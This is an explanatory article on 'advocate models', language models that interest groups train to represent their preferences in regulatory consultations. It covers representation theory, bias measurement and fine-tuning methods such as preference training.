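# Advocate models: language models trained by groups to represent their preferences

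## Why groups might train their own models

An advocate model is a language model that a community or interest group trains, or pays someone to train, to state and defend the group's preferences while others are writing rules. A language model can produce answers, summaries and arguments by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. The rules often govern AI itself, such as what a chatbot may say, but the same arrangement would suit other collective decisions. Several groups each supply a model, and a procedure called the combiner turns the models' outputs into one result.

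In a hypothetical case, a health regulator opens a consultation on what a medical chatbot may say, and three organisations respond. A farmers' union with members who live two hours from a hospital wants the chatbot to give doses and first-aid instructions outright. A patients' association, which includes people hurt by bad advice, wants every such answer to state its uncertainty and refer the user to a clinician. A civil-liberties group is more concerned about records than doses. It wants the chatbot to answer lawful questions without asking for a name, and to pass nothing to insurers or the police.

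If each organisation sent a ten-page letter, as organisations do now, each letter would answer perhaps thirty of the millions of questions the chatbot will be asked. Probably none of the letters would cover what the chatbot should tell a farmhand who has breathed in pesticide, has a neighbour's leftover tablets to hand, and won't say who he is.

### One model for everybody

A simpler alternative to each group training its own model is a single extrapolating model, which takes in everyone's input and infers what each person or group would say about a new question.

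Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed an early version of this idea in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). A reasonably representative citizens' panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody can convene one for each of millions of value questions. Leike suggested instead paying people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on a sample of these questions, recording them, and training a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and views. Many copies of the model, each given a different background, would then deliberate on new questions and settle each one by vote or compromise. Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press to dispute it. This would start a simulated panel, and if the panel disagreed with the answer, the case could go to a human reviewer.

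*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of extrapolation in a voting procedure. Each of *n* participants writes opinions, and the procedure returns *k* statements to represent them all. It uses a language model for two kinds of query. A discriminative query estimates how highly a participant would rate a statement they have not seen. A generative query takes a set of participants and a number *r*, and returns the statement that maximizes the *r*-th highest rating among them. The procedure requests a statement with *r* = *n*/*k*, assigns it to the *n*/*k* people who rate it highest, removes those people, and repeats until it has *k* statements.

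With perfect answers to both queries, the resulting slate satisfies a condition that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Under this condition, any group of at least *n*/*k* people is large enough to deserve a statement. If all its members would rate some statement at θ or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates at θ or higher.

The real queries are imperfect but worked fairly well. In a trial on abortion policy, the procedure distilled the views of 100 US residents into five statements, and 84 of 100 new participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When Fish and colleagues tested the model's predictions on ratings it had not seen, the average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

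*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's answers get worse. The proof assumes that no predicted rating is off by more than β for any participant and any statement, so the people whose ratings the model predicts worst determine β. If a model predicts city dwellers' ratings accurately and farmers' ratings poorly, the guarantee is weaker for everyone, but the farmers get most of the bad predictions.

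### Bias and capture

Such errors can be hard to see from outside. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example. Two groups of equal size choose between options A and B, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer A. A model predicts the reverse, 20% and 80%. Its overall figure of 50% is still exactly right, so a regulator that checked the model against a national poll would pass it.

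There is some evidence that language models match some groups' positions more often than others'. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared real public comments on proposed US federal rules with comments generated by five language models, none newer than GPT-5. Where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, all five models matched government or industry most often, and four of the five matched labour unions least often. GPT-5 matched industry's position 68% of the time and the unions' 61%, while Llama-3.3-70B matched government's 47% of the time and the unions' 26%. The gap remained when the prompt told the models to act more like labour advocates. Subject matter explains part of the gap, since about three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

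This result partly reflects real opinion, which the models exaggerated, since other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group. The models also had to guess what people thought in the basic test, whereas a system like Leike's would work from recorded deliberations. Such a system should do better, though Leike expected imitation to stay weak on very niche views.

Capture is a separate worry because it can happen even if the model has no flaws. Whoever runs the single model picks the training data, writes the instructions and chooses how to aggregate people's views. A developer that would profit from a permissive chatbot, or a ministry that would prefer a timid one, has only one operator to influence. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) suggests how much control over the inputs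 matters. The researchers built a model that writes consensus statements for small groups, and when they silently left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent. The researchers knew whom they had left out, but a farmers' union would find it much harder to tell that its submission had been dropped from a pile of forty thousand.

Leike's main defence is to publish the simulated deliberations and let anyone rerun them with a different mix of participants. That would help a good deal, but less if the bias were in the model's parameters, because every rerun would reproduce it.

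### A model for each group

Alternatively, each group can train its own model and the regulator can combine the results. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), for instance, connects a pool of small community models to a larger one. The union, rather than the regulator, then decides which resolutions, helpline transcripts and members' judgments go into its model. Before submitting the model, the union can test it on the pesticide question and correct any answer that no farmer would give. If the patients' association trains its model badly, the errors start in one of the three models.

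This still leaves a single point of control, because somebody controls the combiner. The gain therefore depends on whether outsiders can inspect the combiner more easily than a model that does everything. They clearly can if the combiner is a vote or a weighted average, but it's much less obvious that they can if it's a large language model that reads three submissions and writes a summary.

Separate models may also be unnecessary if the regulator only wants a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives without using community models. But then the developer decides what the farmers' perspective is, and the farmers have no model of their own to correct.

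*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the two arrangements, although it gave representatives to individuals, not groups. Each of 746 US participants tried three ways of dividing an AI-safety budget. In the first, they joined a discussion with AI agents themselves. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the personal agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The personal agents and the single AI used the same underlying model with different instructions and no retraining, so the experiment can't show that separately trained models are less biased. It does suggest that people prefer having their own representative to having a single AI write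 the policy.

Unlike a mediator, an advocate model favors one group. Bakker and colleagues trained their model to find wording that a group will accept, and stress that they did not train it to adopt any opinion or to persuade anyone. Its successor, the Habermas Machine, simulates an election among candidate statements, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* treats it as fair only if it is equally accurate for every participant. The farmers' model doesn't have to meet that condition, because it represents only the farmers. The regulator might well use a mediator as its combiner, with the three advocate models supplying the opinions.

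A simulated survey respondent predicts how a member of some group would answer a question. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites evidence that such predictions can be more accurate for majorities than for minorities and can become caricatures, and that more personal context improves their accuracy. Even perfect predictions would only show that, say, 55% of farmers want doses given outright, and the union's position might be different. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out that an organisation's position emerges from the interaction of many people. A union may have reached its own through a conference vote and a deal between dairy and arable farmers.

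A personal assistant serves one user. Leike treats fitting an AI to an individual's preferences as a separate problem from fitting it to a group's. A farmer's assistant could legitimately help draft a comment attacking the union.

### How a group changes a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The union could take a model whose parameters are public and fine-tune it on conference resolutions and advice columns, which would make the model more likely to produce similar text. A model fine-tuned on a community's own texts or judgments is a community language model, and it becomes an advocate model when someone uses it to speak for that community.

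Adjusting every parameter is expensive, so small organisations would probably use low-rank adapters. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. The adapter method leaves a table *W* unchanged, trains two thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to the original, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An organisation can store its adapter as a small file and add it to the base model or remove it.

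Texts show how a group writes, but they don't always show which of two answers its members would choose. Preference training supplies that information. Members see two answers to the pesticide question and mark the better one, and then do the same for many other questions. A reward model learns from these marks to give any answer *y* a score *r*(*y*), usually on the assumption that

P(members prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))).

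An answer that scores two points higher than another, for example, has an 88% chance of being chosen over it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices members made. The union can then fine-tune its language model to give high-scoring answers, or generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Bakker and colleagues used the second method for whole groups. Their system wrote 16 candidate statements, scored each one for each person, and in the main version chose the one with the highest average score.

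A group can also write instructions for a model without changing its parameters, as Anthis and colleagues did. This costs almost nothing, but instructions did not close the union gap in DOCKET, which is a reason to doubt that they are enough on technical subjects.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Ordinary preference training pools everybody's choices and fits the model to the average person. In the consultation, the result might be a vague paragraph about dosing that none of the three organisations asked for. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that averaging treats disagreement as noise, and they define three other aims.

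Under Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population accepts it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance.

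Steerable pluralism means that a model answers questions faithfully from a requested perspective. If the request is as broad as "a farmer", the answer may be a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half the population would state the dose, half of the model's answers should state it. Someone has to choose the population, and the model reproduces common views even when they are harmful.

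An advocate model is a case of steerable pluralism in which the group has fixed the perspective in advance. The other two aims apply to the combiner, which can summarise all three organisations' positions (Overton pluralism) or give a weighted mixture of their answers (distributional pluralism). The regulator may need a single rule about doses, however, and none of the three aims determines what it should be, so the regulator would need a vote, an average or a negotiation to reach one.

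### Three models at the regulator's door

Suppose all three organisations submit their models. The union trained its model on resolutions its leadership wrote, but calls to its helpline suggest that many members are more cautious about doses. It is unclear whether the leadership's position or the members' is the union's view. The patients' association had little money and few texts, and its model sounds much like the base model it started from. If all three organisations started from that base model, they may all have submitted its bias instead of escaping it.

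The regulator then has to combine them. A majority vote would let the farmers and the patients decide the rule on police access to records, even though that rule matters most to the third group. Averaging would encourage groups to exaggerate, since an association that wants moderately strict warnings could pull the result its way by training its model to favor extremely strict ones. Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the outcome when their instructions made them less cooperative. Could the regulator detect exaggeration, or choose a way of combining the models that doesn't reward it?

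An association of drug manufacturers then brings a fourth model, and organic farmers who say the union has never spoken for them bring a fifth. Does each group get a place, and should a civil-liberties group with 3,000 members count as much as a union with 200,000?

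## What it means for a model to represent a group

Before the regulator can tell whether the union's model represents farmers well, it has to decide what representing them would involve. Many political theorists start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In Pitkin's basic definition, to represent people is to "make present again" people who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin then separates several senses of the word, most of which come with a different test for judging a representative.

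### Which of Pitkin's tests a model can pass

Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the job. If that process was legitimate, the representative is authorised, even if they do the job badly. A model can be authorised too, because only the group has to act. The union's conference, for example, could vote to submit a particular version of its model to a particular consultation. But members who elect a spokesperson have usually heard that person speak, whereas the conference would be approving a model without anyone having seen its answers to most questions.

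An audience can also treat someone as a group's representative when nobody has authorized that person to represent it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls people in this position informal representatives. If the regulator prompted an ordinary chatbot to answer as a farmer and relied on the answers, the chatbot would have a representative's influence, and the farmers might never know.

Accountability can mean that people are able to punish their representative, or that the representative has to explain what it did. Farmers can't punish a model, because it has no reason to mind being retrained or withdrawn, though they can punish the officials who commissioned it by voting them out. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes that AI proxies notify investors of every vote and the reasons for it, so that investors can correct the proxy. However, a model can generate reasons for any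 position, and those reasons may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer.

*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) objects more broadly that a model can reproduce the style of institutional speech without holding a position, having obligations or answering to a public. That seems true of a model on its own, but it matters less if the union's officers sign whatever the model submits and answer for it, as they would for a letter their solicitor had written.

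Resemblance is how closely a representative matches the people it represents. A model can resemble farmers only in its outputs, because it hasn't had their experiences, such as living two hours from a hospital. Pitkin distrusted this sense of representation and thought people should choose representatives for what those representatives do. But resemblance is the easiest sense to measure, and most research on language models as representatives has measured it by comparing models' predictions with people's survey answers or votes.

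Representing people can also mean acting for them, which Pitkin describes as promoting their interests in a way that responds to their wishes. A model might do this well, since it can answer thousands of questions that no official has time for. But Pitkin adds that the people represented must be able to judge for themselves, and should have no serious, lasting conflict with what the representative does in their name. If a model gives four thousand answers on behalf of farmers, they can't object to the ones they haven't read.

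Finally, symbolic representation depends on whether people accept their representative. There is some evidence on this from the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which personal agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between a single AI and direct participation. But each participant had their own agent, which is easier to accept than one shared with 200,000 other people.

### Same words, same steps or same result

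Authorisation and accountability depend mostly on what the union does, while resemblance and acting for others depend on the model's outputs. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives the last two a mathematical form, though for individuals rather than groups.

Jarrett and colleagues describe a decision procedure that runs in rounds. The state *x* is everything that has happened so far. Each participant responds with an utterance *u*, with probability π(*u* | *x*), and the procedure τ turns the utterances into the next state. The last state is the outcome ω, which gives each participant a payoff. π* is how the real people behave, and π′ is the behaviour after models have replaced some or all of them. Jarrett and colleagues consider three ways in which π′ could be equivalent to π*.

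Under the **same words** test, the model must produce every utterance with the same probability as the person, so π′(*u* | *x*) = π(*u* | *x*) for all *x* and *u*. This test is too strict because a farmer's spelling and turns of phrase rarely affect the result. It is also too lax in one respect, because a model that matches the person only approximately at each step can drift far from what the person would say over several rounds.

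**Same transitions.** This compares the people and the models one round at a time. Take any function *Q* that gives a number to a state and the utterances made in it, and calculate its expected value one round later:

E over *x*′ from τ(*x*, *u*), and over *u*′ from π(*x*′), of *Q*(*x*′, *u*′).

The two behaviours are equivalent if this value is the same for every procedure and every *Q* in a chosen class. Jarrett and colleagues prove that only exact clones are equivalent if the class contains every possible procedure and function, so the test is then no looser than matching words. A function that scores 1 for "whilst" and 0 for "while" would be enough to distinguish a farmer from a model that used the other word.

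**Same expected payoff.** This runs the procedure to the end and compares only what the participants can expect to get out of it. A model may then write however it likes, as long as its wording makes no difference to anyone's expected payoff. Jarrett and colleagues choose this version. Their measure of how far a model falls short is the largest gap it produces across a class of procedures and payoff functions:

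max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] under π*, E[*Q*(ω)] under π′ ),

where *L* is some measure of difference and zero is a perfect score.

Under this definition, whether a model represents someone depends on the procedure, which has some odd consequences. In a yes-or-no vote, the union's model only has to vote the right way, while in a negotiation it would need to reflect which trade-offs the farmers would accept. If a procedure ignores the farmers completely, any model represents them perfectly. A model that won the farmers more than they could have won themselves would fail to represent them, because their payoff would differ from what they would have received if they had taken part themselves. That makes sense for a simulation but less sense for an advocate, since people often hire a lawyer because the lawyer will do better than they would.

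### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues wanted to use models in simulations, to test decision procedures cheaply before trying them on people. They stress that they are not proposing models as substitutes for human accountability.

Their data came from the research behind the Habermas Machine. People in the UK, in groups of three to five, each wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted a consensus statement. Each person then critiqued the draft, and the model revised it. The dataset covers 1,662 sessions with 2,290 participants.

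The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. The models replaced people only at this step. For each person, the prompt contained the question, the person's opinion, the draft, and what they had written about other questions. Demographic details alone worked much worse than this personal writing. The researchers tested the models on 462 participants whose data they had kept out of training.

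In one test case, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The large fine-tuned model wrote a response that agreed with the draft and included the same worry, while the small one wrote a bland sentence about how well the draft captured the nuances.

The researchers then had the consensus model revise its drafts using the generated critiques, and estimated how much each participant would agree with the result. Critiques from models without fine-tuning lowered the estimated agreement significantly. Critiques from the fine-tuned models lowered it little or not at all, even when the models replaced everyone in the group.

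This is a good result for fine-tuning, but it has two weaknesses. First, another language model estimated the agreement, and nobody asked the participants whether they endorsed what a model had written for them. Second, the procedure made the test easier to pass. Replacing one person's critique changed the final statement much less than replacing everyone's, probably because the consensus model tends to disregard outlying critiques, as Jarrett and colleagues observe. For somebody with unusual views, a poor representative could therefore lead to the same final statement as a good one.

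### Delegates and trustees

Matching what people would do is different from doing what is good for them. A delegate follows people's stated preferences, while a trustee uses independent judgement about their interests. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them. Burke said Parliament was not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", but a pool of advocate models is rather like one.

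The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld points out that the usual contrast between delegates and trustees combines three separate questions: whose good a representative pursues, whose judgement it relies on and how far it responds to sanctions. The union's model is designed to serve farmers, and the union can withdraw it at any time, so the remaining question is whose judgement its answers should follow. On the pesticide question, a delegate model would argue for giving the farmhand a dose, as the union's resolutions demand. A trustee model might conclude that farmers would live longer with a warning and a referral, and would then argue for the same answer as the patients' association while representing the farmers.

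Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tried both roles on US policy questions. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary voters. As a delegate, a language model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The trustee's vote went to the option with the higher discounted total:

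*U*(α) = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅.

Suppose "yes" scores 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and "no" scores 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 50. If α is 1, later years count fully and "yes" wins 360 to 315. If α is 0.5, "no" wins about 111 to 95. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

They ran this on four models, all since superseded, and also recorded how each model voted when it had no voter to represent. On contested policies, the trustee votes moved towards these defaults as the weight on the long term increased. GPT-4o's delegate votes matched its default 63% of the time, and its long-term trustee votes matched it 83% of the time. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

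The change varied widely between groups. For Republican profiles, agreement with the defaults on contested policies rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. A trustee changed votes most for the groups whose stated views differed most from the model's.

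Trustees did better on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit to weigh against the bias. But the models' default positions matched the expert consensus on every one of these questions, so the trustee votes may have moved towards the default in both cases. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need questions on which experts agree and the model's default is wrong. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the predicted votes were accurate or whether the trustee votes would benefit the voters.

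A possible middle course is to predict what people would want if they had more time and information. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* suggests doing this for investors and letting them confirm or reject the predictions. A union could do the same with a sample of its members. Without such a check, it would be hard to tell whether a prediction reflects what a better-informed farmer, for example, would want or just the model's default opinion.

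### A union split 60 to 40

So far the represented party has mostly been one person with one set of preferences. Suppose instead that the union polls its members on whether the chatbot should state a dose outright, and 60% say yes while 40% want it to refer the user to a clinician first.

The union's model could follow the majority and always argue for doses. It could also reflect the split, either by reporting both positions with their shares or by arguing for doses in 60% of its answers. A third option is to average members' preferences, which requires a scale. If the 60% prefer a caution level of 2 out of 10 and the 40% prefer 9, the average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8, a level no member chose.

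The choice can reverse the result even if no farmer changes their mind. Suppose the regulator counts members, and the union has 200,000 while the patients' association has 100,000, who all want a referral. If the union's model gives only the majority view, doses win by 200,000 to 100,000. If it reports the split of 120,000 for doses and 80,000 for referral, referral wins by 180,000 to 120,000.

Investment funds could face the same choice. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* describes a scheme in which a fund would predict each investor's vote on a company proposal and add up the predictions, weighted by how much each person had invested. The fund would then choose whether to split its votes in proportion to the totals or cast them all with the majority. If a fund holds 10% of a company and its investors split 60 to 40, proportional voting adds a net 2 percentage points to the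 majority's side, and majority voting adds 10.

The definition from Jarrett and colleagues doesn't settle which is right, because it compares a model with π*, the way a particular person actually behaves, and the union has no π* until somebody decides whose behaviour counts. If π* is how all 200,000 members would vote, a model that reports the split would reproduce the result of a count, but if π* is the behaviour of the union's negotiator, who has a mandate from conference, the majority model is the accurate one. Whoever controls the model inside the union would have to choose between these, and that is a political decision that more accurate predictions wouldn't settle.

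*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* points out that developers can check a personal model against the person, but a collective model has to bring together people who disagree. The thesis models Swiss political parties by creating an agent for each lawmaker from that lawmaker's parliamentary record and having the agents deliberate. It then tests whether the agents' joint statements cover a wider range of opinion within the party than the party's official communications do. This test favors models that show disagreement within the party, but a party that wants to bargain as a bloc might reasonably prefer a different standard.

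The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought the difficulty arises whenever one person represents many. In her example, a Latino representative may end up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Reporting the split within a group would help, but it would also weaken the group's position in a negotiation. If 40% of the answers from a union's model support the other side, the regulator has little reason to concede anything.

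My preference would be irrelevant to a regulator, but the combiner does narrow the options.

The 60–40 split is useful for counting members, but a negotiator usually needs a single position and some idea of how much the union would give up.

### Measuring whose points a model makes

Whichever definition a group adopts, someone has to measure whether the model meets it. The DOCKET study by Spangher and colleagues shows how difficult that is. It collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, and tested models against 43,371 claims from comments on 558 sets of proposed rules. It found that most models agreed least often with labour unions.

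By Pitkin's test of resemblance, the models matched the public much better in style and lines of argument than in the claims they made. Only 18–30% of their claims matched one that a commenter had made, while their style and lines of argument matched 65–82% of the time. Among GPT-5-mini's claims, 0.8% drew on personal experience and 86% recommended modifying a proposal, compared with 5.8% and 44% of people's claims.

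An obvious way to check whether models neglect a particular group is to calculate a "lift":

lift = the group's share of matched claims / the group's share of all comments.

A lift of 1 is supposed to mean that a group is covered fairly. An earlier version of the study reported a lift of two to four for unions, or two to four times their share. Spangher and colleagues then randomly shuffled the group labels within each docket, the file for one rulemaking. The lift for unions was still 2.75, even though the labels no longer showed who had made which claim.

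The cause was the size of the dockets. Models write roughly the same number of claims whether a proposal received a dozen comments or thousands, so a commenter's claim is more likely to be matched in a small docket. Union claims are concentrated in small dockets, many of them about aviation. Suppose that one docket has 100 comments, 20 of them from unions, and another has 400, none from unions, with one claim in each comment. A model matches ten claims at random in each docket. On average, two of the 20 matches will be union claims, or 10%, while unions wrote 4% of the comments. The lift is 2.5, even though the model did not favor any group.

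The corrected index compares a group's matches with the number expected from a random draw from the same docket. In the example, there are two union matches against an expected two, which gives an index of 1. On the real data, the combined figures for all groups fell between 0.97 and 1.04. This rules out a large bias in whose points the models cover, but not a bias of a few percent.

The unions' problem is therefore mainly the stance models take. Models raised the unions' points about as often as expected by chance, but were more likely to take the opposite side. That finding depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as opposing. Four other models rechecked a sample and confirmed only 18–33% of the "opposing" labels, mostly relabelling the rest as merely related. The gap for unions remained, however, when two other models rejudged all the comparisons.

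The same kind of baseline is useful for testing whether an advocate model matches its own group's claims more often than another group's model would. Spangher and colleagues ran a version of this test with prompts telling a model to write as one of seven kinds of commenter, such as a union or an industry body. Claims written for a group matched that group's real claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance, while claims written for other groups matched them 1.03 to 1.07 times as often as chance. The prompts changed which side a model took far more than they changed the points it made.

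Supplying facts from other public comments helped more than the prompts did, raising the share of GPT-5's claims that matched a real one from 18.1% to 24.7%. This suggests that the models lacked information about what commenters know and care about, and a union's helpline records and conference papers contain a good deal of it.

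## How a group's model is trained

To train its model, the farmers' union has to choose the data, a training method and a test of whether the model represents farmers' preferences. Each kind of data leaves something out. Conference resolutions give the union's official positions but don't show how a frightened member asks for help. Helpline calls show this, but only for members who had a problem. A survey can reach members who never call or write, but it records which boxes they tick but not why.

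### Learning from what people post

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the community language model as a way to find out what supporters of each US party think. The researchers sampled about a million active American Twitter users. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. For each party, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 4.76 million of its supporters' tweets, posted between January 2019 and 10 April 2020.

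The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Joe Biden is the", and had it finish the sentence 1,000 times. A separate program scored each completion as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive), and the researchers took the average as the community's stance. They then compared the stances with a survey of 3,080 US adults that began on the date of the last tweets. Respondents had rated 30 public figures and social groups from 0 to 100, and the researchers used the models' stances to predict which party's supporters rated each one higher.

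The fine-tuned models were right 97% of the time on average. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored 93% when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", a difference of about one item out of 30. A plain keyword search of the tweets also scored 93%, so most of the information could be found in the tweets without a language model. Of the completions that Jiang and colleagues checked, 65–70% matched a tweet in the training data.

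The test was also fairly easy, since always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. A union's model could pass a similar test by correctly predicting that farmers like outright doses more than patients do, even if it was wrong about whether most farmers want them.

### Manifestos, surveys and upvotes

CommunityLM depends on a guess about who belongs to each community. Manifestos avoid that problem because parties publish them as their own positions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses the 2024 manifestos of 15 UK parties and treats each as the authoritative statement of the party's position after internal deliberation. That is a good reason to use manifestos, but they usually leave out the views that lost in that deliberation.

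Survey answers include a group's minority views, but the training method can still discard them. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues used answers to Pew surveys to train models for 13 US demographic groups, such as Republicans and people on low incomes. A language model rewrote each survey question as something a person might ask a chatbot, then wrote a reply arguing for each possible answer. Each group's model was trained to prefer the reply arguing for the group's most common answer and to reject the others. If 40% of farmers wanted a referral and the rest didn't, this method would train the farmers' model not to argue for one.

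Members can also judge real text, as online communities do when they vote on comments. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, on subjects from video games to legal advice. A comment counted as valued if its score was in the top 5% for its community, and not valued if it was below the 70th percentile. Voting lets people who don't write comments express their preferences. But scores also depend on when a comment appeared and how many people saw it, so a union would get cleaner data by showing members two answers side by side.

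### From a manifesto to a party model

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) describe how they turned Flemish parties' 2019 election manifestos into models that argue for those parties. They then had the models negotiate a coalition agreement. The system runs on consumer hardware, and a union could follow the same steps with its book of resolutions.

The researchers first cut each manifesto into passages that cover one topic. They always cut where a formal section begins. Elsewhere, they use Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to determine whether the next block of text continues the topic. Gemma 3 then turns the policies in each passage into triplets, each containing a question a citizen might ask, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The chosen answer restates the policy in the first person. The rejected answer is just as well written, but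 presents an argument from an opposing ideology or is noncommittal.

Suppose the farmers' union has resolved that medical chatbots should state doses to anyone more than an hour from a hospital. The question in a triplet could be "Should a chatbot tell me how much to take if I can't get to a doctor?" The chosen answer could be "Yes. Our members live hours from help, and we will insist that a chatbot states the dose and the first-aid steps straight away," and the rejected answer "There are good arguments on both sides. Some people value speed and others worry about safety, so it depends on the circumstances."

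Supervised fine-tuning uses only the questions and the chosen answers. The model learns to predict each chosen answer word by word and so picks up the party's voice, writing "we will" instead of "the party proposes". Van Mulders and colleagues argue that the base model's tendency toward neutrality remains after this training, and that a hostile question can bring it out.

The next step, preference training, therefore uses the rejected answers too. The researchers used a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It calculates an answer's score from how much more likely the answer has become during this step:

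*r*(*y*) = β ln( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ).

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The constant β, which Van Mulders and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to π₀. Training widens the gap between the two answers' scores, which raises the probability, under the reward-model formula, that people prefer the chosen answer.

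At the start both scores are zero, so this probability is 50%. Raising it to 88% requires a gap of two points, so the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one has to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Small changes to each word can produce this factor, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If both answers have 60 words, each word of the chosen answer only has to become about 18% more likely and each word of the rejected answer about 15% less likely.

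When the model is in use, it gets the policy text through retrieval. Software searches the party's manifesto for up to five passages close in meaning to the current discussion and adds them to the prompt. Even so, about 29% of the points in the negotiated agreements had no source in a manifesto, and the models often invented details such as budgets and deadlines.

A union would probably want to change two things about this recipe. First, Gemma 3 writes the answers that the party model learns from, and the recipe has no step where the party checks the triplets, so any misreading of a policy ends up in the training data. Second, the rejected answers train the model to avoid balance. If the union wanted its model to say that members disagree about doses, it would have to write some chosen answers that say so.

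### Would a prompt be enough?

Van Mulders and colleagues leave a comparison with prompted models to future work, so their results don't show that fine-tuning was necessary. An ordinary model given the same manifesto passages and told to speak for the party might have done as well. Other researchers have compared the two approaches, and which works better seems to depend on how much the prompt contains.

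Naming a group in the prompt does very little to make a model answer as that group would. Zhao and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions where groups' most common answers differed. Without steering, the models picked the intended group's answer 29% of the time. A one-line prompt naming the group raised this to 30%, supervised fine-tuning to 38% and DPO to 41%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with prompting is uneven, because the fine-tuned models learned from at least 13,500 pairs of replies per group. The comparison between the two training methods is fairer, since both used the same pairs. DPO gained more in 83% of cases, which supports the decision by Van Mulders and colleagues to add preference training.

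VASTU provides stronger evidence for fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues tested how well models could tell valued comments from the rest. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random valued comment above a random unvalued one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Small text classifiers trained separately for each community did best, at 0.74. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62, even when given the comment being replied to and a description of the community.

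Plain prompts also led models to reject over 80% of the comments that communities valued. GPT-4o tended to mark down short replies, in-jokes and swearing, all of which some communities enjoy. But the wording of the prompt may have inflated the 80% figure, because models had to judge whether a comment would be in the top 5%, when half of the test comments were. A model that expected only 5% of them to qualify would nearly always answer no. More elaborate prompts cut the rejection rate for valued comments by nearly 30 percentage points.

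The prompted models also answered only yes or no, which puts them at a disadvantage on AUROC against a classifier that gives probabilities. Fine-tuned language models with 4 billion parameters were limited to the same answers and still reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.71 when they could see the preceding comment. I would put more weight on the comparison between prompted and fine-tuned models than on the 80%.

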